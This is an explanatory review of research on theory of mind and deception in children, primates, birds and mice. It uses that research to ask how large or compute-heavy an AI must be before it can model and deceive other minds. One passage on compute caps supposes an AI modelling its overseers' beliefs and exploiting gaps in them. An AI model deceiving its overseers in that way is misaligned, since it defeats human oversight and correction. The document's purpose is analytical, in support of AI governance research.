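# Theory of mind and strategic deception in children, apes and birds as evidence on minimum scale

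## What is being compared, and why would it matter for AI?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing, wanting and believing to others, and to use them to predict behaviour. Human children pass the standard test of it at about four. For more than forty years psychologists have also looked for it in great apes, monkeys, ravens and jays, often by studying deception, because an animal that misleads a rival at the right moment seems to know something about the rival's mind. Some of these animals have brains that weigh only a few grams, which bears on whether an AI system must be very large, or need a great deal of computation to train, before it can model other minds and deceive them.

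### The false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because assuming them helps predict what another individual will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get at bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, in another they lay beyond the bars, and in the other two a box stood in the way, once with heavy cement blocks in it. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as the actor stepping onto a box), and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the tape with the cement blocks.

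Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They acknowledged that she might instead have recognised a familiar sequence of events and chosen the picture that completed it, or chosen what she would have done in the actor's place. In the second case, she would have attributed a purpose to him but inferred nothing about what he knew.

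Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, saw a more general problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024). When two animals share a mental state, one can predict what the other will do by consulting its own state. A convincing test therefore needs a case in which their mental states differ, such as when one of them has a false belief.

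Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a puppet play for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used the play to compare autistic children with others in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). In Leslie's (2000) account, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is gone, Ann moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child, who has watched all this, where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

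The right answer is the basket. To reach it, the child has to consider that Sally wants the marble and believes it is still where she left it. The story works as a test because a child who consults only its own knowledge says "the box". A false-belief task is any test of whether the subject expects someone to act on a belief that the subject knows is wrong.

### Seeing, knowing and believing

Small changes to the Sally story separate three levels of the ability. If Sally is in the room but a screen blocks her view of the box, a child who realises that she cannot see it is tracking what another person sees. If Sally was outside when Ann first hid the marble, a child who expects her not to know where it is is tracking knowledge and ignorance. That child has to remember what Sally witnessed earlier, because her present posture doesn't reveal it. In the original story, the child has to represent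 a false belief, since the marble is in the box but Sally thinks it is in the basket. The child should then expect Sally to go straight to the basket, whereas she might search anywhere if she simply didn't know where the marble was.

In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues explain why attributing knowledge differs from attributing belief. An observer can credit others with knowing only what the observer takes to be true, but can credit them with believing anything. Knowledge also differs from sight, because it can come from hearing or inference. Phillips and colleagues conclude that tracking knowledge is the more basic ability, and that non-human primates can do it without being able to attribute beliefs. Call and Tomasello (2008) had similarly concluded that chimpanzees have a "perception–goal psychology" but no human-like psychology of belief and desire. A reply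 to Phillips and colleagues, *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates* (2021), disputes their conclusion, citing newer tests in which apes and macaques looked ahead to the place where a mistaken agent would go.

Understanding what others want is a separate branch of theory of mind, and it too can be demanding. Krupenye and Call argue in *Theory of mind in animals* that to recognize that another's desires conflict with its own, an animal must keep the two perspectives separate, much as it must when another holds a false belief. "This species has a theory of mind" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one ability is not by itself evidence for a more demanding one.

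### Deception with and without a theory of mind

Much of the deception in nature takes no thought, so deception alone does not show that an animal has reached the highest grade, even though "to deceive" ordinarily means to give someone a false belief. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) sets out the psychologist Robert Mitchell's 1986 definition of deception, which makes no reference to the deceiver's mind. Under this definition, deception occurs when one organism registers a signal from another and responds in a way that fits the signal's usual meaning, but that meaning is false in this case and the sender benefits.

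Mitchell sorted deceivers into four levels by what controls the deceptive act. The examples here are among those that Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, takes over from him:

- Fixed mimicry. Some butterflies have wingtips that look like the heads of their predators. The butterfly cannot do otherwise, and only selection over many generations can change the pattern.
- A triggered act. An anglerfish carries a worm-like lure between its eyes and moves it only when prey is present. The fish inherits this rule and does not learn it.
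- A learned trick. The animal repeats an act because the act has paid off before.
- Intended deception. The deceiver plans to mislead, and adapts the plan to what the target has done and is doing now. Only here does the deceiver have to represent the target's mental states.

One of Mitchell's examples of a learned trick shows that an animal can deceive without a theory of mind. A dog finds that people pet it more when it seems to have a hurt foot, so it starts limping whenever people are around. Its owners now falsely believe it is hurt, and the dog benefits. But the dog need only have learned that limping near people leads to petting. It needs no belief about what its owners believe, as Courtland stresses, and may treat them as complicated objects that respond to a limp.

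Primatologists mostly use a different definition, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten introduced in 1985 and restated in *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988). Tactical deception is an act from an animal's normal repertoire that the animal uses rarely and outside its usual, honest context, so that a familiar individual is likely to misread it to the actor's advantage. In one of their cases, a young male baboon attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over the hill. The male stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a rival troop. The adults stopped and looked the same way, and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing.

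This definition excludes butterflies and anglerfish because it requires that the act also have an honest use. It does not settle what the baboon understood, since a male could have learned the trick after once escaping a beating because a real leopard came into view. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, accept that tactical deception often needs no representation of the victim's false belief. Strategic deception is a narrower term for deception that the deceiver adjusts flexibly to what the target sees, knows or believes, although even then an outside observer can see only the adjustment.

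### The behaviour-rule objection

A behaviour rule is a learned or inherited link between observable cues and actions, which predicts behaviour without representing mental states. The limping dog probably follows one. Any animal that passes a test might be following one too, which is a problem for the whole field. Experimenters can show an animal only cues, such as open eyes, a turned head, or a rival's presence when the food went into the box. An animal that responds directly to these cues may do just as well as one that infers a mental state from them.

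Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli gave the objection its best-known form in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they granted that chimpanzees track another's line of gaze in sophisticated ways, but held that this takes only "behavioral, rather than mental, intervening variables". An intervening variable is whatever the animal computes between the cue and the action. A chimpanzee might register that the food lay in front of a rival's open eyes, and act on that, without thinking that the rival saw the food. *Minimal theory of mind* makes the same distinction with an invented case, in which Hannah steals only when she has nobody's eyes in view. Her thefts succeed because people whose eyes she cannot see usually cannot see her, but she does not have to represent that fact about other minds.

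Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had earlier proposed in *Chimpanzee minds* that our ancestors had a system for reading behaviour, and that humans later added a second system that redescribes the same behaviour in mental terms. If this is right, a person and an ape could act alike in an experiment and still differ in what they represent.

One of the two main replies from defenders of animal theory of mind is that it is the simpler explanation. Sceptics need a new rule for almost every new experiment, and Krupenye and Call report that many researchers find a single capacity for reading minds simpler than the growing list of rules. Premack and Woodruff had made the same point jokingly when they said that the ape is not intelligent enough to be a behaviourist. Whiten and Byrne had also suggested a similar criterion, that a monkey represents another's attention if the other's eyes, head and body vary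 widely and attention is the one common factor to which the monkey adjusts.

The other reply is to design a better experiment, and Cecilia Heyes, herself a sceptic, sketched one in 1998. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for the colour of their frames, and finds that one pair blocks its sight. It then meets an individual wearing one of the pairs. It has never seen how others behave in these goggles, so it has to use its own experience to judge whether the wearer can see. Similar experiments have had positive results with chimpanzees and ravens, though some sceptics still find cues that could explain the results. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs do not make the inference.

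This dispute matters somewhat less for the question of scale than for psychology. A rule that reliably misleads a rival does as much damage as insight into the rival's mind, as long as the situation resembles those in which the rule arose. The two differ in unfamiliar situations, where an agent that represents beliefs can work out a new deception. The more unfamiliar situations a supposed rule covers, the harder it is to say how it differs from a theory of mind.

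### The argument from existence

If a raven with N neurons has some ability X, then N neurons are enough for X, and the minimum is at most N. This argument from existence requires only one sound case. Failures in other species do not count against it, because an animal with a larger brain may fail a test from lack of practice or interest. The true minimum is probably lower than N, since N counts the neurons in the whole brain, including the parts that control flight.

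The reasoning depends on three premises. The first is that the animal really has the ability the argument names. d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, filmed wild mice near Warsaw in boxes with a single entrance tube. In 21 of 143 encounters, a black-striped mouse dodged another mouse. In the clearest cases it hid beside the opening, kept still until the pursuer had run past, and slipped out behind it. The researchers call this suggestive of intentional tactical deception. If they are right, intentional deception needs a brain no larger than a mouse's. If the mice only inherited or learned an effective dodge, the films show that a mouse's brain is enough for dodging but provide no evidence about theory of mind.

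The argument also assumes that the measure of size carries over to machines. The size of an artificial network is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A parameter is only loosely like a synapse, the connection between two neurons, and even less like a neuron. Estimates of how much computation a neuron performs differ by orders of magnitude. A ceiling expressed in neurons is therefore firm for brains but becomes much vaguer when converted into parameters or computation.

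Finally, the comparison has to include the process that formed the brain. Natural selection shaped the raven's brain over millions of years, so its wiring is not random when it hatches. Counting only its neurons, or what it learned in its own lifetime, leaves this out. An artificial network usually starts from random values, so its designers and its training have to supply whatever evolution supplied to the bird. This need not require repeating evolution, since a language model learns from text in which people have already described one another's beliefs, mistakes and lies.

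### Three meanings of minimum scale

"How large must it be?" can be a question about the finished system, about the computation spent in forming it, or about the amount of experience it needed. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb connects the three:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Tokens are the pieces of words that the model processes. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes a hundred times as much compute, but the number of parameters stays the same.

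An animal can also be small on one measure of scale and large on another. A four-year-old who has been awake for eleven hours a day has had only about 16,000 hours of experience, but has a very large brain compared with a jay's. The computation that formed that brain is modest if counted from birth and enormous if it includes the child's evolutionary ancestry. So the same child can be evidence that the ability needs little experience without being evidence that it needs little computation.

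The distinction matters because some proposals for governing AI would use compute caps, which are legal or agreed limits on the compute used to train one model, to keep AI from becoming a dangerous agent. A cap limits a model's size and experience only as far as they add to its training compute. If modelling an overseer's beliefs and exploiting the gaps in them takes an enormous training run, a low enough cap would prevent models from developing that ability. But the ability may depend mainly on training pressure, meaning whatever in selection, experience, data or reward favours it. In that case a developer could produce it well below the cap, perhaps without intending to.

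## When do children understand false beliefs?

Children pass the standard verbal test only at about four. Since 2005, some psychologists have argued that infants in their second year already expect people to act on false beliefs, but that the verbal test is too demanding for them to show it. Many of the infant results have failed to replicate, so researchers still dispute when the ability begins.

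### The verbal tests

An explicit test asks the child for an answer or a deliberate choice. The original puppet play by Wimmer and Perner (1983) has the same plot as the Sally story, with a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. Each child saw two such stories and had to point to where the character would look. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

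Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used the Sally version in 1985. Of 27 typically developing children, aged about four and a half on average, 23 said that Sally would look in the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did. Every child could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so those who failed had followed the story. The autistic children were almost twelve on average and had a higher verbal mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, so passing seems to depend on something more specific than years of experience or general ability.

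Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer to false-belief questions more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months, and did better than chance from about four. There are usually two places to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time. The youngest children therefore consistently name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing.

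Children in every country with enough data made the same shift from below chance to above it, although not at exactly the same age. Some changes to the task, such as making it clear that somebody had moved the object as a trick, helped older and younger children about equally. If three-year-olds understood false beliefs and failed only because of the task's other demands, we would expect an easier task to help them most.

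### The infant experiments

Implicit tests measure spontaneous behaviour, such as where a child looks, without asking the child a question. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-month-old infants understand false beliefs?*, used the fact that infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then changed boxes, and on some trials the actor did not see it move. When she later reached into a box, the infants looked longer if her choice did not fit what she should have believed, for example if she reached into the box that now held the toy even though she had not seen the toy move there.

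Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) tested two-year-olds with anticipatory looking, a method which researchers later adapted for apes. If a child looks at a place before an agent acts there, the look counts as a prediction of what the agent will do. The children watched films of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. They learned that when the windows lit up and a chime sounded, she would reach through a window for a toy. A puppet then moved the toy, either while she was watching or while a ringing telephone distracted her.

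The test film had two versions. In the "last box" version, the woman saw the puppet move the toy from the first box to the second, then turned away while the puppet removed it from the scene. She should believe it was still in the second box. In the "first box" version, she turned away before the puppet moved the toy, so she should believe it was still in the first box. A child who just looks where the toy was last would pass the "last box" version and fail the other. Southgate and her colleagues reported that children looked at the correct window in both.

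Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) gave eighteen-month-olds a chance to help an adult. The adult put a toy in a box, and someone else moved it to another box. The adult then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had seen the move, the children tended to help him open it. If he had missed the move, they more often got the toy for him from the other box, as though they understood that he wanted the toy and was wrong about where it was.

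### What happened when others repeated them

Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished replication attempts in 2018. According to Zimmer's summary of their count in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method. In 2021 two laboratories, working with some of the original authors, also failed to replicate Southgate and her colleagues' anticipatory looking result.

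Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski, in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, gave 66 two-year-olds several of the tests. They used Southgate's original films, a game in which an adult with a true or false belief interacted with the child, and a new looking-time film. The original films and the game did not reproduce the earlier results. In the looking-time film, children looked longer and had wider pupils when an agent acted against his belief, but the effect depended on the order in which they saw the outcomes. A child's results on one test did not predict results on another, whereas different explicit tests do correlate, as expected if they measure the same ability.

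One suspicion was that a single trial per child is too noisy. In 2017 Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues showed each child twelve short films, six of each version, and found that three- and four-year-olds looked at the correct place 54% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, repeated this with 185 children, testing many of them at two, three and four. Combined over both versions, the children were not above chance at any age. They were above chance in the "last box" version and below chance in the "first box" version, as they would be if they looked where the object was last. Their scores did not improve with age, although children start to pass the verbal test during these years.

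Adults have trouble with these films too. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* (Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy, 2019) used a more engaging version with chocolate in place of the ball. The first experiment had to test 217 adults to get usable data from 125, largely because many did not anticipate the woman's reach even in the practice films. The adults looked much longer at the correct window in the "last box" version, but showed no preference in the "first box" version. They looked at the last box less if the woman had seen the puppet take the chocolate away, so they were not only following the chocolate. Adults certainly understand false beliefs, so if their gaze doesn't show it in this test, a toddler's failure in the same test is only weak evidence that the toddler doesn't understand them.

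Kaltefleiter and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Barone and colleagues in which infants did better on looking-time tests than on anticipatory looking or interactive tests. But the meta-analysis also found that the positive results came mainly from early studies with small samples.

### ManyBabies 2

Researchers on both sides, including some who ran the original studies and some whose replications failed, formed a consortium called ManyBabies 2 to settle the matter. They started with a simpler question than false belief, which was whether toddlers' anticipatory looks distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports the results from 47 laboratories, which tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

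The consortium made a new animated film in which a bear chases a mouse into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y. The mouse comes out of one of the two lower exits and hides in a box beside it. The bear follows through the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds. A viewer who understands that the bear wants the mouse should look at the exit next to the mouse's box. Each viewer saw this four times, and both toddlers and adults looked at that exit more than chance would predict. The film thus solved one problem with earlier films, in which many viewers made no prediction.

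In the test films, the mouse hid in one box and then switched to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear left briefly but returned in time to watch the switch. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel, left through a door at the back, and returned only after the mouse was in the second box. The bear then entered the tunnel and the picture froze. Viewers who keep track of what the bear has seen should look more at the tunnel exit leading to the mouse in the knowledge condition than in the ignorance condition. The main comparison used only the first test film each person saw.

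The statistical models that the consortium fitted imply the following shares of looking time at the exit beside the mouse, where 50% means no preference:

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | about 58% | about 38% |
| Toddlers | about 56% | about 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted. Toddlers showed the opposite of the predicted difference, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was. The evidence for this reversal was fairly strong in looking time, with a Bayes factor of 21, meaning the data were 21 times as likely under a model with a difference between conditions as under one without. It was weak in the direction of the first look, with a Bayes factor of 2.4. Neither older toddlers nor those who had anticipated well in the practice films clearly did better than the others.

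In the manuscript that Zimmer includes, the consortium offers several explanations, all of them after the fact. The toddlers may have found the knowledge film boring, because it was the fifth in a row in which the bear watched the mouse hide. They may not have understood that the bear could see nothing, since its back remained visible through the door. They may also have failed to notice what the bear was watching. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals nearly twice as often as toddlers, who mostly watched the mouse, but toddlers who looked back and forth more did no better on the test. A much more generous explanation is that the toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to give the bear a hint so that the game could go on, though the data do not directly support this.

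The result is little evidence about false beliefs, because the bear had not seen the mouse hide and so had no false belief about which box it was in. The result also doesn't show that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy gave a parent more help in finding it if the parent had not seen where it went. The film therefore failed to detect an ability that toddlers seem to have, which is mainly a problem for anticipatory looking as a method. Even the adults expected the bear to come out on the wrong side, as if ignorance always led to mistakes, although a bear that doesn't know where the mouse is hiding is equally likely to come out on either side.

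*Child Development* accepted the design before the laboratories collected their data. The paper was under review there in 2025, a university repository still listed it as an unrefereed preprint in February 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared since. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, count it among several ManyBabies projects with null or reversed results. They conclude that larger samples make an average more certain but do not show what a long look means. The consortium's next step is to test a simpler contrast, for example with a bear that stays in place while something blocks its view.

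### Early competence, two systems or late understanding

Some researchers think that infants have the same concept of belief as adults, and that three-year-olds fail the verbal test because they have to interpret an odd question and suppress the first answer that comes to mind, the object's real location. Some of the best evidence comes from *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022). Fifteen-month-olds watched a character who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box. Someone swapped the toys, and then two onlookers each opened a box for the character. If the onlookers had seen the swap, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If the onlookers had not seen it, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where that toy had been, which now held the other toy. The toddlers apparently judged the onlookers by what they were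 trying to do, given what they believed.

This result is harder to explain by where a toddler happens to look. Another common objection, that infants merely look longer at whatever is visually new, has also weakened. In a meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that infants look longer at surprising events independently of visual novelty. However, their analysis covers infant research more broadly, so it cannot show that any particular false-belief result holds.

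A second group, following Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, proposes two systems. The early one is fast and automatic, and only registers where somebody last encountered an object. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes this as a limited way of tracking a belief, which fails when the belief has to be combined with other mental states or depends on subtler properties. The later system is slower and more flexible, and children use it to answer the experimenter's question at four. This would explain a result by Clements and Perner (1994), who told children a story like Maxi's and watched their eyes before asking the question. From just under three, children looked at the place where the character wrongly believed the object to be, but then gave the other place as their answer.

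The two-systems view predicts that the early system will fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is, since it tracks only where things are. Low and Watts reported this failure in 2013, but Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that eighteen-month-olds succeed in a task of this kind. The failed replications also weaken this view about as much as the first view, because it was designed to explain infants' success.

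Sceptics think that children do not understand beliefs until about four. An infant might pass most of the tests above without any idea of belief, by following a behaviour rule such as "people go to where they last saw a thing". They can point to the children who failed the "first box" version, to the lack of correlation between infant tests, and to three-year-olds who are consistently wrong when asked.

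If infants who pass are only following a rule, their scores need not predict later understanding. In a 2012 study by Thoermer and colleagues, anticipatory looks at eighteen months did predict success on the verbal test at age four. Dörrenberg and colleagues point out that this held only for verbal tests with the same story, in which an object changes place, so both tests may have measured skill at following such stories. A later study by Poulin-Dubois and colleagues found no link between infants' scores and their later performance.

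At present the sceptics have the better explanation of the anticipatory looking results. The main reason to think they may be wrong comes from the experiments on looking time and on toddlers' preferences. Either way, it is well established that children of four and a half can usually say what a mistaken person will do next.

### How much learning the ability takes

A one-year-old has had about 4,000 waking hours of experience, and a four-year-old about 16,000. If one-year-olds already understand false beliefs, the ability takes at most a quarter as much experience as the verbal test suggests. That difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs. The number of neurons hardly differs between the two ages, since a child has nearly all of them at birth.

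One-year-olds and four-year-olds differ far more in the kind of experience they have had. A one-year-old says a few words at most, while a four-year-old has heard millions, many of them in talk about what people want, know and think. If infants already understand false beliefs, either evolution supplies most of the ability or watching people is enough to learn it. If the understanding comes only at four, much of it may come from language and conversation.

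The argument from existence can safely rely on four-year-olds. The infant results could lower the limit on the experience required, but only if they hold up.

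## What brings on false-belief understanding and lying in children?

Children fail the Sally test at three and pass it a year or so later. In that time their brains mature and they gain experience, much of it in conversation, and either could cause the change. Studies of deaf people and training experiments can partly separate the two, and they suggest that experience, especially of language, matters more than brain maturation. Children also begin to lie reliably at about this age, and in one experiment honest three-year-olds started to lie after a few lessons about what other people think.

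### Brain growth

The brain grows little between the ages of three and four. Its average volume is roughly 1.1 litres at three, a little under 1.2 litres at four and 1.3 litres in young adults, and the number of neurons barely changes over that year. Peter Huttenlocher's counts in post-mortem tissue suggest that the density of synapses in the frontal cortex is already at about its peak at this age.

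The wiring between brain regions changes more. Grosse Wiesmann, Schreiber and colleagues (2017), in *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind*, scanned 17 three-year-olds and 26 four-year-olds and gave them two false-belief tasks on the same day. One was a version of the Sally story with a mouse puppet. In the other, the children found pencils in a chocolate box and had to say what the mouse would think was inside, given that it had not looked. Three-year-olds got 8% of the questions right, far below chance, and four-year-olds got 65% right, slightly above chance.

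The scans measured how water moves through white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. As these fibres mature, they grow and gain an insulating sheath, and water moves more in a single direction. Children with higher false-belief scores had more mature white matter near several regions that adults use when they think about beliefs, and most of these associations remained after the researchers adjusted for language and self-control. Regardless of age, children with higher scores also had a stronger connection between the temporal and frontal lobes through a tract called the arcuate fascicle. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues suggest that this tract helps children represent a belief as somebody's belief, and note that it is very weak in other primates.

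However, the age-related differences in white matter explained only 4 to 10% of the variation in scores beyond what age and the other abilities explained. The three-year-olds and four-year-olds were also different children, so the scans do not show how any child's brain changed. Even if they did, the changes in white matter could be either a cause or a result of the children's improvement, because practice also changes white matter.

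### Deafness and late language

Studies of deaf children can separate the effects of language from those of most other experience. A deaf child whose parents are deaf usually learns a sign language from birth. But most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom sign fluently, so they often get their first full language years late, even though they see as much of family life as other children. In 2007 Brenda Schick and colleagues compared 176 deaf children, aged about four to eight, with 42 hearing children. The deaf children of deaf parents did as well on theory-of-mind tasks as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were delayed on the tasks, whether they used speech or American Sign Language.

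*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children who learn language late are also late to pass false-belief tasks, even when the tasks use as few words as possible. This makes it less likely that they simply misunderstood the experimenter's questions. Their vocabulary and their grasp of complement clauses both predicted how well they did. A sentence with a complement clause, such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", can be true even though the marble is somewhere else. A child who masters such sentences has a way to keep track of what somebody thinks separately from what is true.

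Deaf children in Nicaragua were a more extreme case. They had no common sign language until new schools brought them together around 1980 and they invented one. The first pupils' language was rudimentary and had few signs for mental states. Younger children learned it from them and expanded it, adding signs for knowing and thinking.

In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults from the first group and adolescents from the second. They used picture stories to keep words out of the test. In one, described in Scientific American, two boys store a toy under a bed, and one of them moves it after the other has left. The signer chooses the last picture, which shows the returning boy looking either under the bed or in the new place. The adults generally failed, although they had lived among other people for more than twenty years, and the younger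 signers did much better. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their false-belief scores rose. The study tested fewer than twenty people, but brain growth cannot explain the adults' improvement, because their brains had stopped growing.

Some deaf people never learn a shared language and rely on homesign, gestures they work out with their families. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied adult homesigners and concluded that watching other people interact does not make up for missing language. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, report that adult homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience could work out what another person sees and pass a task about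 how their own view of something had changed, but showed only a limited understanding of other people's false beliefs.

Some of the evidence from deafness is less clear. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a comparison of deaf and hearing young adults on harder tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or a double bluff. The deaf participants did worse, and neither a cochlear implant nor early signing predicted their scores. But the group of native signers was small, and the test relied on written language, so it may have measured reading as much as theory of mind.

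### Training children on beliefs and on language

Training can also improve children's understanding of false beliefs. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg randomly assigned 60 preschoolers to practise false-belief stories, complement clauses or relative clauses (as in "the boy who has red hair"). The false-belief training improved false-belief scores but not grammar. The complement training improved both, even though its sentences were about what people had said, not what they thought. Children who practised relative clauses did no better on false belief than before, so language practice in general was not enough.

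Children can get better at false-belief questions without practising them. Virginia Slaughter and Alison Gopnik showed this in *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996), with three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test. Over two weeks, some of the children did tasks about belief and got feedback on their answers, while others did tasks about desire and perception. Both groups then did better on false belief than a control group that had done tasks on number conservation, the principle that spreading out a row of objects does not change how many there are.

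### How lying develops

A child passes the Sally test by predicting somebody else's mistake, but has to cause one to lie successfully. Children start deceiving very early if any attempt to mislead counts. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) asked parents about 16 kinds of deception and estimated from their answers that a quarter of children have used at least one by 10 months, half by 16 months and nearly all by 38 months. Two-year-olds mostly deceive through actions or very simple replies, such as pretending not to hear that it is time to tidy up, according to the University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*. Three-year-olds make things up, for example that a ghost ate the chocolate.

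Parents may read too much into what a baby does, and in one of the survey's validation studies, children's scores were unrelated to their performance on laboratory deception tasks. Many of the earliest cases could be learned tricks, like the dog's limp.

In the peeking game, one of the two games that laboratories mostly use, an experimenter asks a child not to look at a hidden toy, leaves the child alone with it, and later asks whether the child peeked. When Angela Evans and Kang Lee tried this with two- and three-year-olds in 2013, most of the children peeked. The two-year-olds mostly admitted it, while more of the three-year-olds denied it. Most of the liars then gave themselves away by naming the toy when the experimenter asked what it was. To keep up the lie, a child has to work out what somebody who had not peeked would say. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices,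 and Contextual Factors* reviews studies in which false-belief understanding predicted whether preschoolers lied, and understanding beliefs about beliefs predicted whether they kept up the lie.

In the hiding game, the child hides a sticker or sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes are closed. The experimenter asks where it is and always looks under the cup the child indicates. If that cup is empty, the child keeps the prize. Many young three-year-olds tell the truth ten times in a row and lose the prize every time.

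Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, played ten rounds of this game with 97 Chinese children and repeated it twice at intervals of about four months. They also tested whether the children understood that someone who has not seen something may not know about it, and whether they understood false belief.

| Average age | Lies in ten rounds | Passed the knowledge test | Passed the false-belief test |
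|---|---|---|---|
| 46 months | 4.6 | 33% | 10% |
| 51 months | 6.2 | 60% | 30% |
| 54 months | 8.4 | 89% | 51% |

At the first visit, the children lied in nearly half the rounds, although only one in ten passed the false-belief test. Many must therefore have won rounds without being able to pass the test. The experimenter in this game never becomes suspicious, so a child can win by following the behaviour rule "point to the empty cup".

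Deceiving a less trusting opponent requires more than always lying. PsyPost describes a similar game in which children older than seven, like adults, mostly lied but sometimes told the truth, so that their opponent could not win by always choosing the box they hadn't indicated. This is strategic deception because the child adjusts to what the opponent will come to expect. It appears about three years after most children pass the Sally test.

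### Does understanding beliefs lead to lying?

Children with a better theory of mind lie slightly more. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.17 and 0.23, so theory of mind accounts for roughly 3 to 5% of the variation in lying. Self-control matters too, because to lie, a child has to hold back the true answer, which comes to mind first.

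Studies that follow the same children over time give mixed results on whether false-belief understanding leads to more lying. Zhao and colleagues found that it did not predict later lying. Children who understood early on that other people can want different things did lie more four months later, and there was weaker evidence that understanding what other people know and having more self-control also led to more lying. Wang and colleagues followed 104 children who were about eight months older at the start than the children in the first study. A child whose false-belief score was one standard deviation higher told about a quarter of a standard deviation more lies four months later, after adjustment for age, verbal ability, self-control and family background. Lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. The results may differ partly because Zhao and colleagues used a single false-belief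 story, which few of their children passed at first, while Wang and colleagues scored several questions.

Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested the causal link directly in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). They chose 42 three-year-olds who had told the truth in all ten rounds of the hiding game, and randomly assigned them to training on theory of mind or on reasoning about quantities. Each child had six sessions, one every other day. In one theory-of-mind task, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, children discovered that a pencil box held something other than pencils and then had to say what another person would expect to find in it.

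When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about minds lied in about six of ten rounds and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month. Losing the game cannot explain it, because both groups had lost equally often beforehand.

The experiment does not show which part of the training mattered. Also, a child who never lies may be unwilling rather than unable to lie. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* points out this general problem in the research. But lessons about pencil boxes seem unlikely to make children more willing to lie, so the children had probably learned how lying works.

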